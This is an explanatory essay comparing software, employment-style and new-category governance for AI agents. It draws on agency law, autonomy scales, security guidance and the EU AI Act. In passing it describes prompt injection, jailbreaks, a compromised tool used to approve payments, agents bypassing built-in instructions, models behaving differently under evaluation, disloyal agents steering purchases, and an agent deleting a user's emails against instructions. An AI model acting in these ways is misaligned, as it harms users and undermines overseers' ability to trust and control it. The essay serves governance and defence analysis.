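# Should AI agents be governed like software, like employees, or under a new category of oversight?

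## What AI agents are and what a governance category decides

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, with limited human involvement. A system that finds a hotel, logs in to a booking site and pays for the room is an agent, while a chatbot that only suggests a hotel is not. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers, approve purchases and update records, which involves accounts, data and money that belong to people and firms. Companies, courts and regulators therefore have to decide whether to apply the rules for software and other products, the rules for employees and others who act on someone's behalf, or new rules.

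Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) found no consensus on what an AI agent is when it wrote its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), so it described common features instead: some independent planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test because it catalogues specific products, 30 of them on the market at the end of 2025. To be included, a system had to be able to run with little oversight, pursue a broad objective through at least three tool calls of its own, change something in its environment, and handle vague instructions. The index adds that verbs such as "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computation and do not imply human-like intentions.

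### How an agent works

The core of a present-day agent is a language model, a program that takes in text (and often images) and produces text in reply. On its own, it can only reply. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) lists what engineers build around it. Planning breaks a large task into smaller ones. Memory stores facts and earlier results outside the model so that they can be retrieved when needed. Tools are other programs that the model can call, such as a search engine, a company database or a payment service. Many tools require credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that show a request comes from an authorised account. A person sets the agent's goal.

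These parts run in a loop. The model receives the goal and produces a plan and a first action, which is a command to one of the tools. The surrounding software carries out the command and returns the result to the model, which uses it to produce the next action. The loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished, a preset limit is reached, or somebody stops it.

Kolt's example of a task is arranging an overseas holiday. Suppose a user asks for a week by the sea in March for under $2,000. The plan might be to compare destinations, fix the dates, book a flight and a room, and check whether the user needs a visa. The model calls a search tool, which returns a list of fares. The cheapest is for a night flight, and the agent rules it out because a note in its memory from an earlier conversation says the user dislikes them. The agent opens the airline's site with the user's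 saved login and fills in the passenger form. The site returns an error because the last seat at that price has gone, so the model makes a new plan with a flight a day later. At the payment page, the agent pauses for approval or charges the stored card, depending on how it is configured.

The agent in this example, not the user, chose the airline, the neighbourhood and the cancellation policy, and a bad choice costs money immediately, before anyone has reviewed it. Kolt illustrates the same difference with phishing, where a chatbot can explain how to run a campaign, while an agent can run it. Outsiders can also manipulate the agent, because the text of every web page it opens enters the loop, and a malicious page can contain instructions that the model then follows. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

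### Two meanings of "agent"

Computer scientists use the word "agent" broadly. In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, it covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which arguably includes a thermostat. Lawyers use the word more narrowly, for a person who acts on behalf of another person, called the principal. Agency law determines when an agent's acts bind the principal or make the principal liable. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's influential 2006 summary of American law, requires both parties to agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. An employee who buys supplies for a firm is an agent in this sense, and so is an estate agent who sells a house for its owner.

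*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) illustrates the main rules with an example. A principal asks an agent to send a document overnight, spend no more than $100 and make sure it arrives by 10 a.m., but names no carrier. The law gives the agent implied authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to require. Paying one carrier $95 when the post office charges $75 would probably count as reasonable, given recent trouble with the mail. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and may have to cover the extra $50. Agents also owe a duty of loyalty, so an agent sent to buy goods for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000 cannot keep the difference. Economists study the same difficulties of delegation as "agency problems."

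The holiday booking looks much like the errand, since in both cases an incomplete instruction has to be filled in by whoever or whatever receives it. But the software never agreed to anything, and it has no $50. Riedl and Desai make the second point when they note that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties, while software agents cannot. The Restatement concludes that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", not agents, though it qualifies this with "at present". Kolt treats that conclusion as the apparent consensus and cites legal scholars on both sides of it. One possible reconciliation, which Kolt takes from Samir Chopra and Laurence White, is that the case for applying agency law grows with the system's autonomy. Kolt uses agency law more cautiously, as a source of concepts for thinking about AI agents, and leaves open whether the doctrine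 applies to them directly.

### Levels of autonomy

It helps to have a scale for autonomy, and engineers have built such scales for decades. The history in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) starts with a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. For AI agents, IMDA, Staufer and colleagues, and the TrustX framework all draw on the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). The levels differ in the role they leave to the user.

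Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, tools and computer stay the same. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and opens the reports while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page. At level 2 the user is a collaborator who shares a plan with the agent. The user might keep the data analysis, give the agent the reading, and take back any task midway. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does the work but asks about preferences along the way, and the user can pause it and request changes but may not be able to take over directly. At level 4 the user is an approver, and the agent comes back only when it is stuck or when an action needs approval, for instance at a login screen. At level 5 the user is an observer,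 with an activity log and an emergency off-switch, and the agent delivers a finished report with code and charts.

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, because only the user's role changes between these versions. A very capable agent can ask permission before every step, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also covers an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues that links the two more closely, with higher levels of autonomy becoming possible as AI systems become more capable. The views are compatible if capability limits how much autonomy is sensible and the developer picks a level below that limit.

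A product change from 2026 supports the idea that the user's role in overseeing an agent is a design decision. Claude Code, a coding agent, could ask its user to approve actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a new default for users on several paid plans, in which an automated check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. Anthropic reports that in its tests the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. The new default setting moves many users from approver towards observer.

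How much an agent decides is also separate from what it can act on, which IMDA calls its action-space, or "authority". Feng and colleagues point out that an agent whose only tool is a calculator can work all day without supervision and do little damage. But an agent with a browser and a bank login can do a lot of harm between two approvals. Any rule based on autonomy alone will therefore misclassify some agents.

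A single product can also span several levels. Staufer and colleagues used developers' public documents to place chat assistants mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. They placed business platforms at 1 or 2 while an employee was designing an agent, and often at 3 to 5 once that agent was running. ChatGPT Agent ranged from 2 to 4.

### What a category decides

Calling an agent software or an employee matters because, in practice, each label comes with ready-made answers to five questions.

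| Question | Ordinary software | Human employee | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does anyone check before use? | Whether this version works and is secure | Qualifications, references, sometimes a licence | open |
| Who grants authority? | An administrator, by setting what the program's account can reach | The employer, through a role and instructions, with room for judgement | open |
| Who watches? | Technical staff, through logs and alerts | A manager, colleagues and auditors | open |
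| How does anyone correct or stop it? | The maker issues a fix; the administrator cuts off access or shuts it down | The employer gives feedback, retrains, disciplines or dismisses | open |
| Who pays for harm? | The maker or seller for a defect, where the law counts software as a product; otherwise often whoever used it carelessly | The employer, for harm in the course of the job; the employee may be liable too | open |

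The last row draws on two legal doctrines. Product liability is a maker's or seller's duty to pay for harm that a defective product causes, as when a kettle's faulty wiring starts a fire. Vicarious liability is an employer's duty to pay for harm that an employee does in the course of the job, even if the employer was not at fault. For example, a delivery firm that chose and trained its driver well must still pay if the driver carelessly hits a cyclist. The cyclist could also sue the driver, who has legal personhood, meaning the legal status to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. Companies also have legal personhood, but AI agents do not, so under present law somebody else has to pay for any harm an agent does.

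The usual candidates for responsibility for an agent are the developer, which builds the AI model or the agent product, and the deployer, the person or organisation that puts the agent to work. Neither knows everything about how the agent works and how it is used. For example, businesses assemble their own agents on HubSpot's Breeze platform, and Staufer and colleagues observe that HubSpot cannot foresee every use and the businesses cannot inspect the model. Products also differ in how their agents can be stopped. Twenty of the 30 products in the index have a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four that run autonomously have none documented, and on some business platforms the only choice is to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

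### Firms, courts and regulators ask separately

Six cyber security agencies from five countries give an example in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). An organisation lets an agent handle purchasing approvals and correspondence with suppliers, and gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action came from a trusted account.

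Inside the firm this is first a failure of access controls, the settings that limit what an account can reach, and the security team will treat the agent as software. The purchasing director may see a problem of delegation, because no new clerk would have been given the power to alter contracts and approve payments on the first day without review. If a supplier later sues over an altered contract, a court has to decide whether the agent's act binds the organisation, as it would for a clerk under agency law. A regulator might ask whether the product was safe to sell, or whether the firm supervised it properly. The same agent may therefore be treated as software for one purpose and like staff for another, since a court can regard it as an instrument even if the firm has given it a line manager. The six agencies lean towards treating agents as software, because they see AI systems as "fundamentally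 IT systems" that belong within existing security practice. They also warn that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always carry over to agents.

Companies have begun to argue over how to label AI agents when the label serves their interests. Many websites keep a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. Perplexity, which makes the browser agent Comet, argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch a page for a user, and so need not follow the file. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. The companies disagreed over whether a piece of software could visit a shop on the same terms as the customer who sent it.

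There are three broad positions on how to govern AI agents. The first is that agents are software, and developers and deployers should control them through testing, restricted access and liability for defects. The second is that agents exercise judgement on someone's behalf, and whoever puts them to work should delegate to them, supervise them and answer for them much as an employer does for staff. Advocates of the third position, a new category, think neither set of rules is enough. They propose registers that tie each agent to a responsible person, legal duties for the agents themselves, or companies that humans own and AI agents run.

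## The case for governing agents as software

Supporters of the software view point out that a firm buys or builds an agent, configures it, connects it to other systems, updates it and eventually retires it, as with any other business application. GRC Report's *The “AI Employee” Is a Governance Failure Waiting to Happen*, an opinion piece by a risk professional, adds that an agent has no employment contract, professional licence, assets or career to protect. A manager cannot discipline it, and a court cannot make it pay. On this view, a job title does not make an agent accountable as an employee is, and it invites a firm to blame the agent for people's choices about its access and supervision.

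Software controls could be too weak for agents even if the employee label is empty. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), law professor Deven Desai and computer scientist Mark Riedl try to show that these controls are strong enough. They argue that agency law is a good guide to what can go wrong when someone acts for someone else, and that engineering is the better way to prevent it.

### Agency law as a list of harms

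Desai and Riedl start by treating agency law as a specification, which engineers use to define what a system must and must not do. The law's rules exist because human agents sometimes exceed their instructions, put their own interests first, or leave outsiders unsure whom they are dealing with.

They then set aside agency law's remedies, which rely on an agent's consent and fear of penalties. For example, if a buyer conceals that he is purchasing for somebody else, the law makes him a party to the contract. The seller can then demand payment from him, which gives buyers a reason to say whom they are buying for. This rule would not change how a program behaves, because a program has nothing to lose.

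Desai and Riedl look for an engineering method to prevent each of the harms, which they sorted into four problems in their 2025 paper. An "errant tool" exceeds the user's wishes, and a "bad tool" helps a malicious user do more damage. An agent may also be disloyal, serving the company that supplies it at the user's expense, or third parties may not know whom it acts for. The 2026 article relies mainly on programming interfaces to prevent errant tools and on training to prevent bad ones. They admit that current engineering has not dealt with loyalty.

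### How an interface limits a purchase

An application programming interface (API) specifies the formats in which programs exchange requests and replies. Programs need APIs because they run separately and cannot read each other's memory. Programs on the internet usually follow a client-server design. The client sends requests, and the server holds the data and carries out or refuses each request. Web browsers and AI agents that shop online are both clients.

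An agent's developer describes each available tool in the model's prompt, along with the information the tool requires. The model calls a tool by writing its name and the required information. If the developer has not connected that tool, the text has no effect.

Desai and Riedl illustrate this with a customer called Marla, who asks an agent to buy the best record player under $500. The agent queries a search engine and then several shops, whose servers return products, prices and ratings. It recommends a model at $399, and Marla agrees. The agent sends the shop's server the product details, her address, her card number and her account credentials. The shop's server contacts the bank's server, which verifies the card, adds the debt to her balance and confirms the payment. The shop sends the record player only after that confirmation. If Marla has asked for alerts on payments above $250, the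 bank emails her, and she can ask the card company to stop the transaction. She can also dispute the charge afterwards.

In a second example, Marla, now a historian, asks an agent to acquire any references to an obscure theory of evolution but forgets to set a maximum price. The cheapest copy of one rare book costs $24 million because two sellers' pricing programs have been pushing each other's prices up. (Amazon carried a listing at about that price in 2011.) The agent places the order. The card company's server declines the charge because it exceeds Marla's credit limit, a check that works however badly the model judges the purchase. The shop's server then cancels the sale, and the agent reports that it failed to buy the book.

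Desai and Riedl consider this stronger than the discipline agency law imposes on a person. An employee with a company card can ignore a spending rule, and the law deals with the consequences later. A seller may have to take a human buyer's word about whom he represents and whether that person can pay, whereas a server checks both before the sale goes through. Shops can also refuse requests from any agent whose purchases lead to too many returns and disputed charges, which gives its developer a commercial reason to reduce errors.

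The book example makes the argument look stronger than it is, however, because $24 million is far above almost anyone's credit limit. If the book had cost $900, the payment would probably have cleared, because the bank checks how much Marla can borrow, not how much she would willingly pay for a book. Desai and Riedl mention a smaller case, in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought a Washington Post reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery and fees, without asking first, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before any significant action. The reporter learned of the purchase from a card notification and could still have cancelled it. Existing payment systems therefore limit the size of a mistake and help to undo it, but somebody has to add a tighter limit if smaller mistakes matter.

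### Training and the missing duty of loyalty

Interfaces offer less protection against a user who wants to cause harm. To stop such users, Desai and Riedl rely on value alignment, training that brings a model's output into line with human values. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, some of it harmful. People or another model then score its responses, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Most developers aim for responses that are helpful, honest and harmless. A well-trained agent should refuse a request to phone in a bomb threat. A user who gets around the training with a specially written prompt, known as a jailbreak, still needs a telephone service. Providers such as Twilio require an account, which could help investigators identify its owner.

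Training is the weaker of these safeguards. A bank's server applies the credit limit every time, but training only changes how likely a response is. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies warn that agents may bypass a system's built-in instructions in order to reach a goal.

Desai and Riedl concede that neither safeguard covers loyalty. In a variation on the first example, the agent has a budget of $450 and pays $350 for a record player that another shop sells for $300. Its training may have led it to favour the seller's stand against animal cruelty, or the company behind the agent may earn a commission. The price is within the budget, the payment clears, and the user never learns of the cheaper offer. A human agent who took a secret commission would breach the duty of loyalty.

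OpenAI's 2025 specification for its models shows how such conflicts can arise. It ranks the platform's instructions first, then those of the business building the product, then the user's. In one example OpenAI approves of, a shop's AI assistant declines to sell a competitor's product and offers the shop's own. Few customers would object, since they would expect the same from a human sales assistant. The ranking becomes a problem when users believe the agent works for them.

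Desai and Riedl want developers to train agents to be loyal and to disclose that they are acting for someone. They also propose that an agent explain its plan before taking any step it cannot reverse. For example, if an agent explains that it picked a $150 courier because the request was urgent and gave no price limit, the user can set one. They caution that such explanations may not match the computation behind the choice.

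The loyalty proposal also has a weakness, because it relies on the companies that earn commissions to train the preference away. Desai and Riedl partly address this by suggesting tests that a company could use to show it had built its agent to avoid conflicts of interest. A legislature could then offer some legal protection to companies that pass.

### The controls a firm already has

Banks and shops run the checks on Marla's purchases, but a firm that puts an agent to work on its own systems has to set the limits itself. GRC Report maintains that firms can do this with the disciplines they already practise. The familiar controls carry over, though most need changes. Suppose a retailer wants an agent to answer complaints and issue refunds.

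The retailer would first enter the agent in its software inventory. GRC Report recommends recording the agent's purpose, the supplier of its model, the data it can reach, the systems it connects to and one named owner who answers for it. The retailer would not put the agent into service without an owner. Staff can usually update an inventory when they install a program, but an agent may create other agents to handle parts of a task. The six cyber security agencies therefore recommend regularly comparing the inventory with the agents that are running, and denying access to any that are not listed.

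The refund agent also needs a service account, which is a login for a program instead of a person. A separate account lets the retailer distinguish the agent's actions from those of its staff, and cut off the agent without locking anyone else out. The agencies prefer credentials that expire when the job ends, because a thief can use permanent ones to impersonate the agent. An agent often acts for a particular person, and a service account alone does not show whom. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposes linking each agent's identity to that of its user. The proposal would build on existing standards such as OAuth, which many websites already use to give one program limited access to another.

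Least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the access its task needs, limits what the refund agent can do with its login. It might be able to read orders and issue refunds of up to $100, but have no access to payroll. The agencies give the example of a calendar assistant that breaks the rule because it can open everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Engineers can list in advance the operations a conventional program needs. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply the rule when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", but leave the question open. The agencies suggest granting extra access for a single sub-task, withdrawing it afterwards, and checking permissions at every request. If the system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit one that should have lapsed.

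Testing changes more. For ordinary software, testers feed in known inputs and compare the results with the correct answers. That still works for parts of the refund system, such as calculating sales tax. The agencies recommend testing the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm. Testers should sample several responses to the same prompt, vary the agent's tools and degree of autonomy, and deliberately try to make it misbehave. Results can still shift with small changes in wording, and some models behave differently during an evaluation, so passing a test is weaker evidence of reliability for an agent than for a payroll program.

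Change control requires somebody to review and approve each change before it goes live. In conventional software, these are usually changes to code or settings. An agent's behaviour can also change when the supplier updates the model, when somebody edits the prompt or connects a new tool, or when the agent stores new material in its memory. A retailer that reviews only its own code will miss most of these changes. The agencies recommend keeping an approved list of tools and versions and prohibiting agents from altering their own permissions.

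Once the agent is running, logs let investigators reconstruct what it did. An entry reading "refund issued" would not explain much, so the agencies want logs to cover prompts, tool calls, the information the agent retrieved and changes to its access. Such logs grow very large, and much of their content is repetitive. They also have to be stored where the agent cannot edit them.

If the agent starts refunding the wrong customers, the retailer can shut it down or roll it back to an earlier version. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, which advises Australian government bodies, pairs these measures with secure decommissioning, since an agent that is not properly retired may keep its access. But restoring an earlier version will not recover a refund or unsend an email. The six agencies recommend human approval before actions that are costly or hard to reverse.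 They want designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

### Why the law treats a program as an instrument

When these controls fail, somebody has to answer for the result, and under the Restatement (Third) of Agency it cannot be the program. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that only a person can be a principal or an agent. "Person" here covers individuals, governments, and organisations or other entities with the legal capacity to hold rights and owe duties. A corporation qualifies because the law under which it exists gives it that capacity.

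Computer programs have no such capacity, so the Restatement groups them with animals and inanimate objects, which people use to change their own legal position. Its notes cite a robbery case that depended on the use of a dog as a dangerous weapon, and another in which the court held that nobody can sue a dog. They also draw on an article by Joseph Sommer, who argued that a programmed machine owes no duties, has no will or interests of its own, and cannot be a party to a lawsuit.

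Classifying agents as software keeps responsibility with people, because software cannot bear it. A human assistant who overspends on a delivery may have to cover the difference. If software overspends, the loss falls on the sender who used it or on another person or firm, such as the developer if a product liability claim succeeds. After its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. Desai and Riedl expect companies to try this defence more often if courts start to treat software as an agent in the legal sense. They fear that legal personhood for software would then protect the companies behind it.

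Powell disagrees with the Restatement and argues that it was written with simple automated programs in mind. Newer systems can plan and respond to events nobody anticipated. The Restatement's qualifier "at present" leaves room for change, and Powell would recognise autonomous systems as persons, either directly or through a company they control. Better planning undermines Sommer's claim that a machine merely follows its programming, but it gives the system no money or legal duties, so an injured customer would still need a person or a firm to pay.

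It is harder to say which person or firm that should be. The Restatement refers to the people who use a program, yet a developer may have given a shopping agent instructions that its user never sees. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises two responses. Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals" and argues that agency law has no clear place for them, so she would rework the duty of loyalty to account for their influence. Maarten Herbosch thinks targeted changes to existing liability law would be enough, such as treating flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. Herbosch's answer fits the software view better, but it applies after a defect has caused harm, and a buyer whose agent was influenced by a hidden commission may not know that anything went wrong.

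### Behaviour that does not repeat

Testing, version approval and rollback all depend on a program that behaved well yesterday behaving the same way today, which agents do not reliably do. The six agencies explain that identical prompts can lead to different actions, because models generate text partly by chance and the surrounding material or the environment may have changed. Desai and Riedl accept this premise, noting that earlier software agents had a finite set of possible responses, while a language model can produce any sentence.

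Defenders can reply that the most important limits are outside the model. If the retailer's payment server has a $100 cap, it will reject a $5,000 refund however often the model requests one, and engineers can check the cap with an ordinary software test. Treating the agent as staff would not make it more predictable either. Desai and Riedl observe that lawyers and computer scientists face the same difficulty, since nobody can write complete instructions for a human or artificial agent that works in the outside world.

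This reply is convincing for harms that a fixed rule can describe, such as making too large a payment or opening a database that the agent should never access. It does not help much in deciding whether a particular complaint deserves a refund. For that the retailer has to rely on measured error rates, and the agencies consider current evaluation methods immature. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to widen access in stages and to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. A firm that follows this advice will be safer but will give up many of the uses it might want an agent for.

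### Harm within the agent's permissions

A second objection is that an agent can do damage with access it properly holds. In an example from the six agencies, a company lets an agent write to files across its computers so that the agent can install security updates. An employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow both. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a person with little access gets a program with more access to act for them. Similar harm can occur without a malicious request. An agent meant to maximise a system's running time might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.

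Defenders reply that the company gave the agent too much access. Installing patches does not require permission to delete firewall logs. The system could also have checked the employee's rights, not just the agent's, and refused to delete the logs. The agencies would hold any request to delete logs until a person had reviewed it. They also recommend dividing work among agents with separate roles, so that an agent that reads data cannot act on it.

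Those measures would probably have saved the firewall logs. They help less when the helpful action and the harmful one need the same permission. OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer, can execute any command that the user could type. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that this bypasses the limits set by connecting an agent to only a few tools. They point out that in case studies of malicious behaviour by OpenClaw, a malicious user had started the behaviour every time, often with considerable effort.

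But they also cite an accident in which OpenClaw ignored a Meta security researcher's instructions about archiving and deleted her emails. An agent that tidies an inbox may well need permission to delete messages, and an access rule cannot identify the ones their owner wants to keep. The researcher could have required approval for each deletion or kept a backup, but otherwise she had to trust the model's judgement. The explanation Desai and Riedl suggest before each irreversible step would help her only if she read it, which takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

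## How the EU AI Act, a product-safety law, handles agents

Inventorying, testing and monitoring AI agents is mostly voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act makes some of it law. The Act is the most complete attempt so far to regulate AI as a product. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, before agents were in wide use. It covers companies outside the EU if they sell AI systems in the EU or if people use the output there.

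The Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says the existing definitions of AI systems and models are broad enough to cover them, though it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, agree that the Act applies to most agents but argue that it is poorly suited to them.

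### How the Act works

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can affect its surroundings. An agent that books hotel rooms easily meets this definition.

The Act bans a few practices outright, including some forms of harmful manipulation, and sets transparency rules for systems that interact with people or generate content. Its heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, or because it is used in one of eight listed areas, which include education, employment, essential services and the courts.

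A system's risk class depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. For example, a program that screens job applicants is high-risk, but one that uses the same model to suggest recipes is not.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to set up a process for managing risks, check the training data for bias, design the system so that people can oversee it, and make it suitably accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. The provider then assesses the system's compliance and registers it in an EU database. In most cases no outside body checks the assessment, and no regulator has to approve the sale.

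The Act divides a developer's duties between a model provider and a system provider, though one company can be both. An office agent would involve at least three roles.

| Role | Who it is | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that built the language model | Document the model and inform the companies that build on it; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft |
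| System provider | The company that turned the model into an office agent | If the agent is high-risk, meet the design requirements, assess compliance and register the system |
| Deployer | The firm whose staff use the agent | If the agent is high-risk, follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep logs |

Lawmakers added the rules for providers of general-purpose models late in the negotiations. These models can perform many tasks and run inside many products. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. A model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards this classification.

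A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers of these models can meet their duties. Under the Code, providers should always assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They should also test a model together with tools and other software, as in an agent. By mid-2026, 24 providers had signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused to sign.

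### Classifying an office agent

A company might sell an agent that reads a firm's documents, drafts emails and arranges meetings, but somebody could also use it to sort job applications. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that organisations regularly ask whether such multi-purpose tools are automatically high-risk.

Gardhouse and colleagues call the law on this point unsettled, because a provider might avoid the high-risk class by describing a modest purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make that much harder. A system would count as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting applications. The seller of the office agent would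 therefore have to accept the high-risk duties or state the same clear limits in all its materials.

Suppose the seller consistently excludes hiring from the agent's intended uses, but the firm's personnel department connects the agent to its recruitment files and asks it to rank applicants. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a guide from the industry foundation AAIF, gives a similar example. Under the Act, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose and thereby makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The firm would therefore have to document and assess the agent as a hiring system, even though it bought an assistant.

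A 2026 amendment requires the original provider to help in such cases by supplying technical documents, information about known failures and access for testing. But that duty doesn't apply if the provider "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use, so the firm may get little help.

It is less clear what happens if one employee asks once for a ranking of applicants, against the seller's instructions. The firm may have changed the system's purpose, or the request may be misuse, which the Act treats as outside the intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when a deployer becomes a provider. An agent's planning adds to the difficulty, because a manager might ask only for help filling a vacancy by Friday and the agent might rank the applicants as one of its steps, in which case no person chose the use that determines the risk class.

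The agent would still be high-risk if a manager approved its ranking. Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* explains that, under the draft guidelines, human oversight is required for high-risk systems but does not affect whether a system is high-risk. The firm also could not avoid this classification by splitting the reading and scoring between two agents, because linked systems that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system.

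Gardhouse and colleagues give other borderline cases. An agent that trains staff on the job might or might not count as part of a vocational training institution. A legal agent that analyses leases may come close to evaluating evidence for a court once a lease is in dispute. They also cite a March 2023 study by the appliedAI Initiative, in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI use cases. The study is good evidence that classification by purpose was already difficult, but it does not show how many agents would be hard to classify today, because it predates the final Act and the draft guidelines and was not specifically about agents.

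### When tools and permissions change later

The main criticism from Gardhouse and colleagues is that the Act regulates fixed technical artifacts, meaning models and systems whose risks someone can identify and assess at a particular time. An agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions, all of which can change after that assessment. Better guidance on intended purpose would not address this criticism.

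The firm might never use the office agent for job applications but, six months after buying it, let it change suppliers' bank details and send payments. A mistake or a prompt injection could then cost far more, but the agent would stay in the same class because paying suppliers is not one of the listed high-risk uses. The Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, whereas the new danger comes from what IMDA calls the agent's action-space.

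The Act's high-risk duties do not fit agents perfectly either. Providers must manage risks throughout a system's life, which Gardhouse and colleagues consider a better match for agents than a single test. But the duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, and a provider may have little control over permissions that a customer grants later.

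The accuracy requirement works well for image recognition, where testers can compare the output with a correct label. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast this with an agent that allocates limited housing assistance, which has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so there may be no single correct decision to measure it against. The robustness requirement is more useful because it concerns stable behaviour when conditions change, including during interactions with people and other systems. But the methods the Act suggests, backups and fail-safe plans, help when a component breaks and much less when every component works and the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted.

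The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. People must be able to understand a system's output, override it and stop it in a "safe state", but that state may no longer exist once an agent has sent an email or a payment.

### Responsibility spread over many hands

Gardhouse and colleagues call it a "many-hands problem" when several parties share control and knowledge but none sees the whole risk. The provider of the office agent's model knows how the model performed in tests but not which tools the firm will connect. The system provider knows the product it shipped but not the firm's files or permissions. The firm controls those files and permissions but has the lightest duties of the three.

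The Act's oversight rules show the imbalance between providers and deployers. The provider of a high-risk agent might design an approval step for large payments and explain in the instructions how to use it. The firm deploying the agent must appoint competent overseers, monitor the agent and suspend it if serious risks appear. But according to Gardhouse and colleagues, the firm's general duty to follow instructions does not clearly require it to set up a complex oversight process. This weakness lies in how the Act divides duties rather than in treating agents as software, because lawmakers could require more of deployers without treating agents as employees.

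The Act relies on model providers sharing information with the companies that build on their models. Providers must give these companies a "good understanding" of what the models can and cannot do. But a provider might offer only some general warnings and a statement that its model performs well across many tasks. A company that needs to know how often the model misreads invoices has few ways under the Act to demand an answer.

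Makers of separate tools may have no role under the Act. In the six cyber security agencies' purchasing example, the attacker got in through a minor tool. A company that supplies only such a tool is neither a model provider nor a system provider, and Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act barely governs it. For high-risk systems, the Act relies mainly on contracts between the system provider and its suppliers. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, may publish voluntary template terms for those contracts.

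Other EU laws may cover some of this gap. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers of agents also have duties under the General Data Protection Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act. That act sets security rules for digital products and may apply to some toolmakers.

Enforcement is also divided. National market surveillance authorities generally enforce the rules for high-risk systems, while the AI Office enforces those for general-purpose models. Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office also handles systems whose provider built the underlying model. Different authorities may therefore supervise two nearly identical hiring agents that run on the same model if only one of the sellers built that model.

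### Reporting before release and afterwards

The authorities receive much of their information before a product reaches the market. A model provider must notify the AI Office when it expects a model in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk. Under the Code, the provider also submits a general safety framework and then a report on the specific model, normally by the time of release. Providers of high-risk systems register those systems before sale.

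After release, providers must report serious incidents and update their risk assessments. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is enough. A report that is accurate when the provider files it can reveal little about what an agent does months later with new tools. Incident reports also depend on establishing a causal link to the AI, which is hard when the model, a tool and the deployer's settings all contributed. Gardhouse and colleagues recommend that regulators continuously monitor how agents behave in use.

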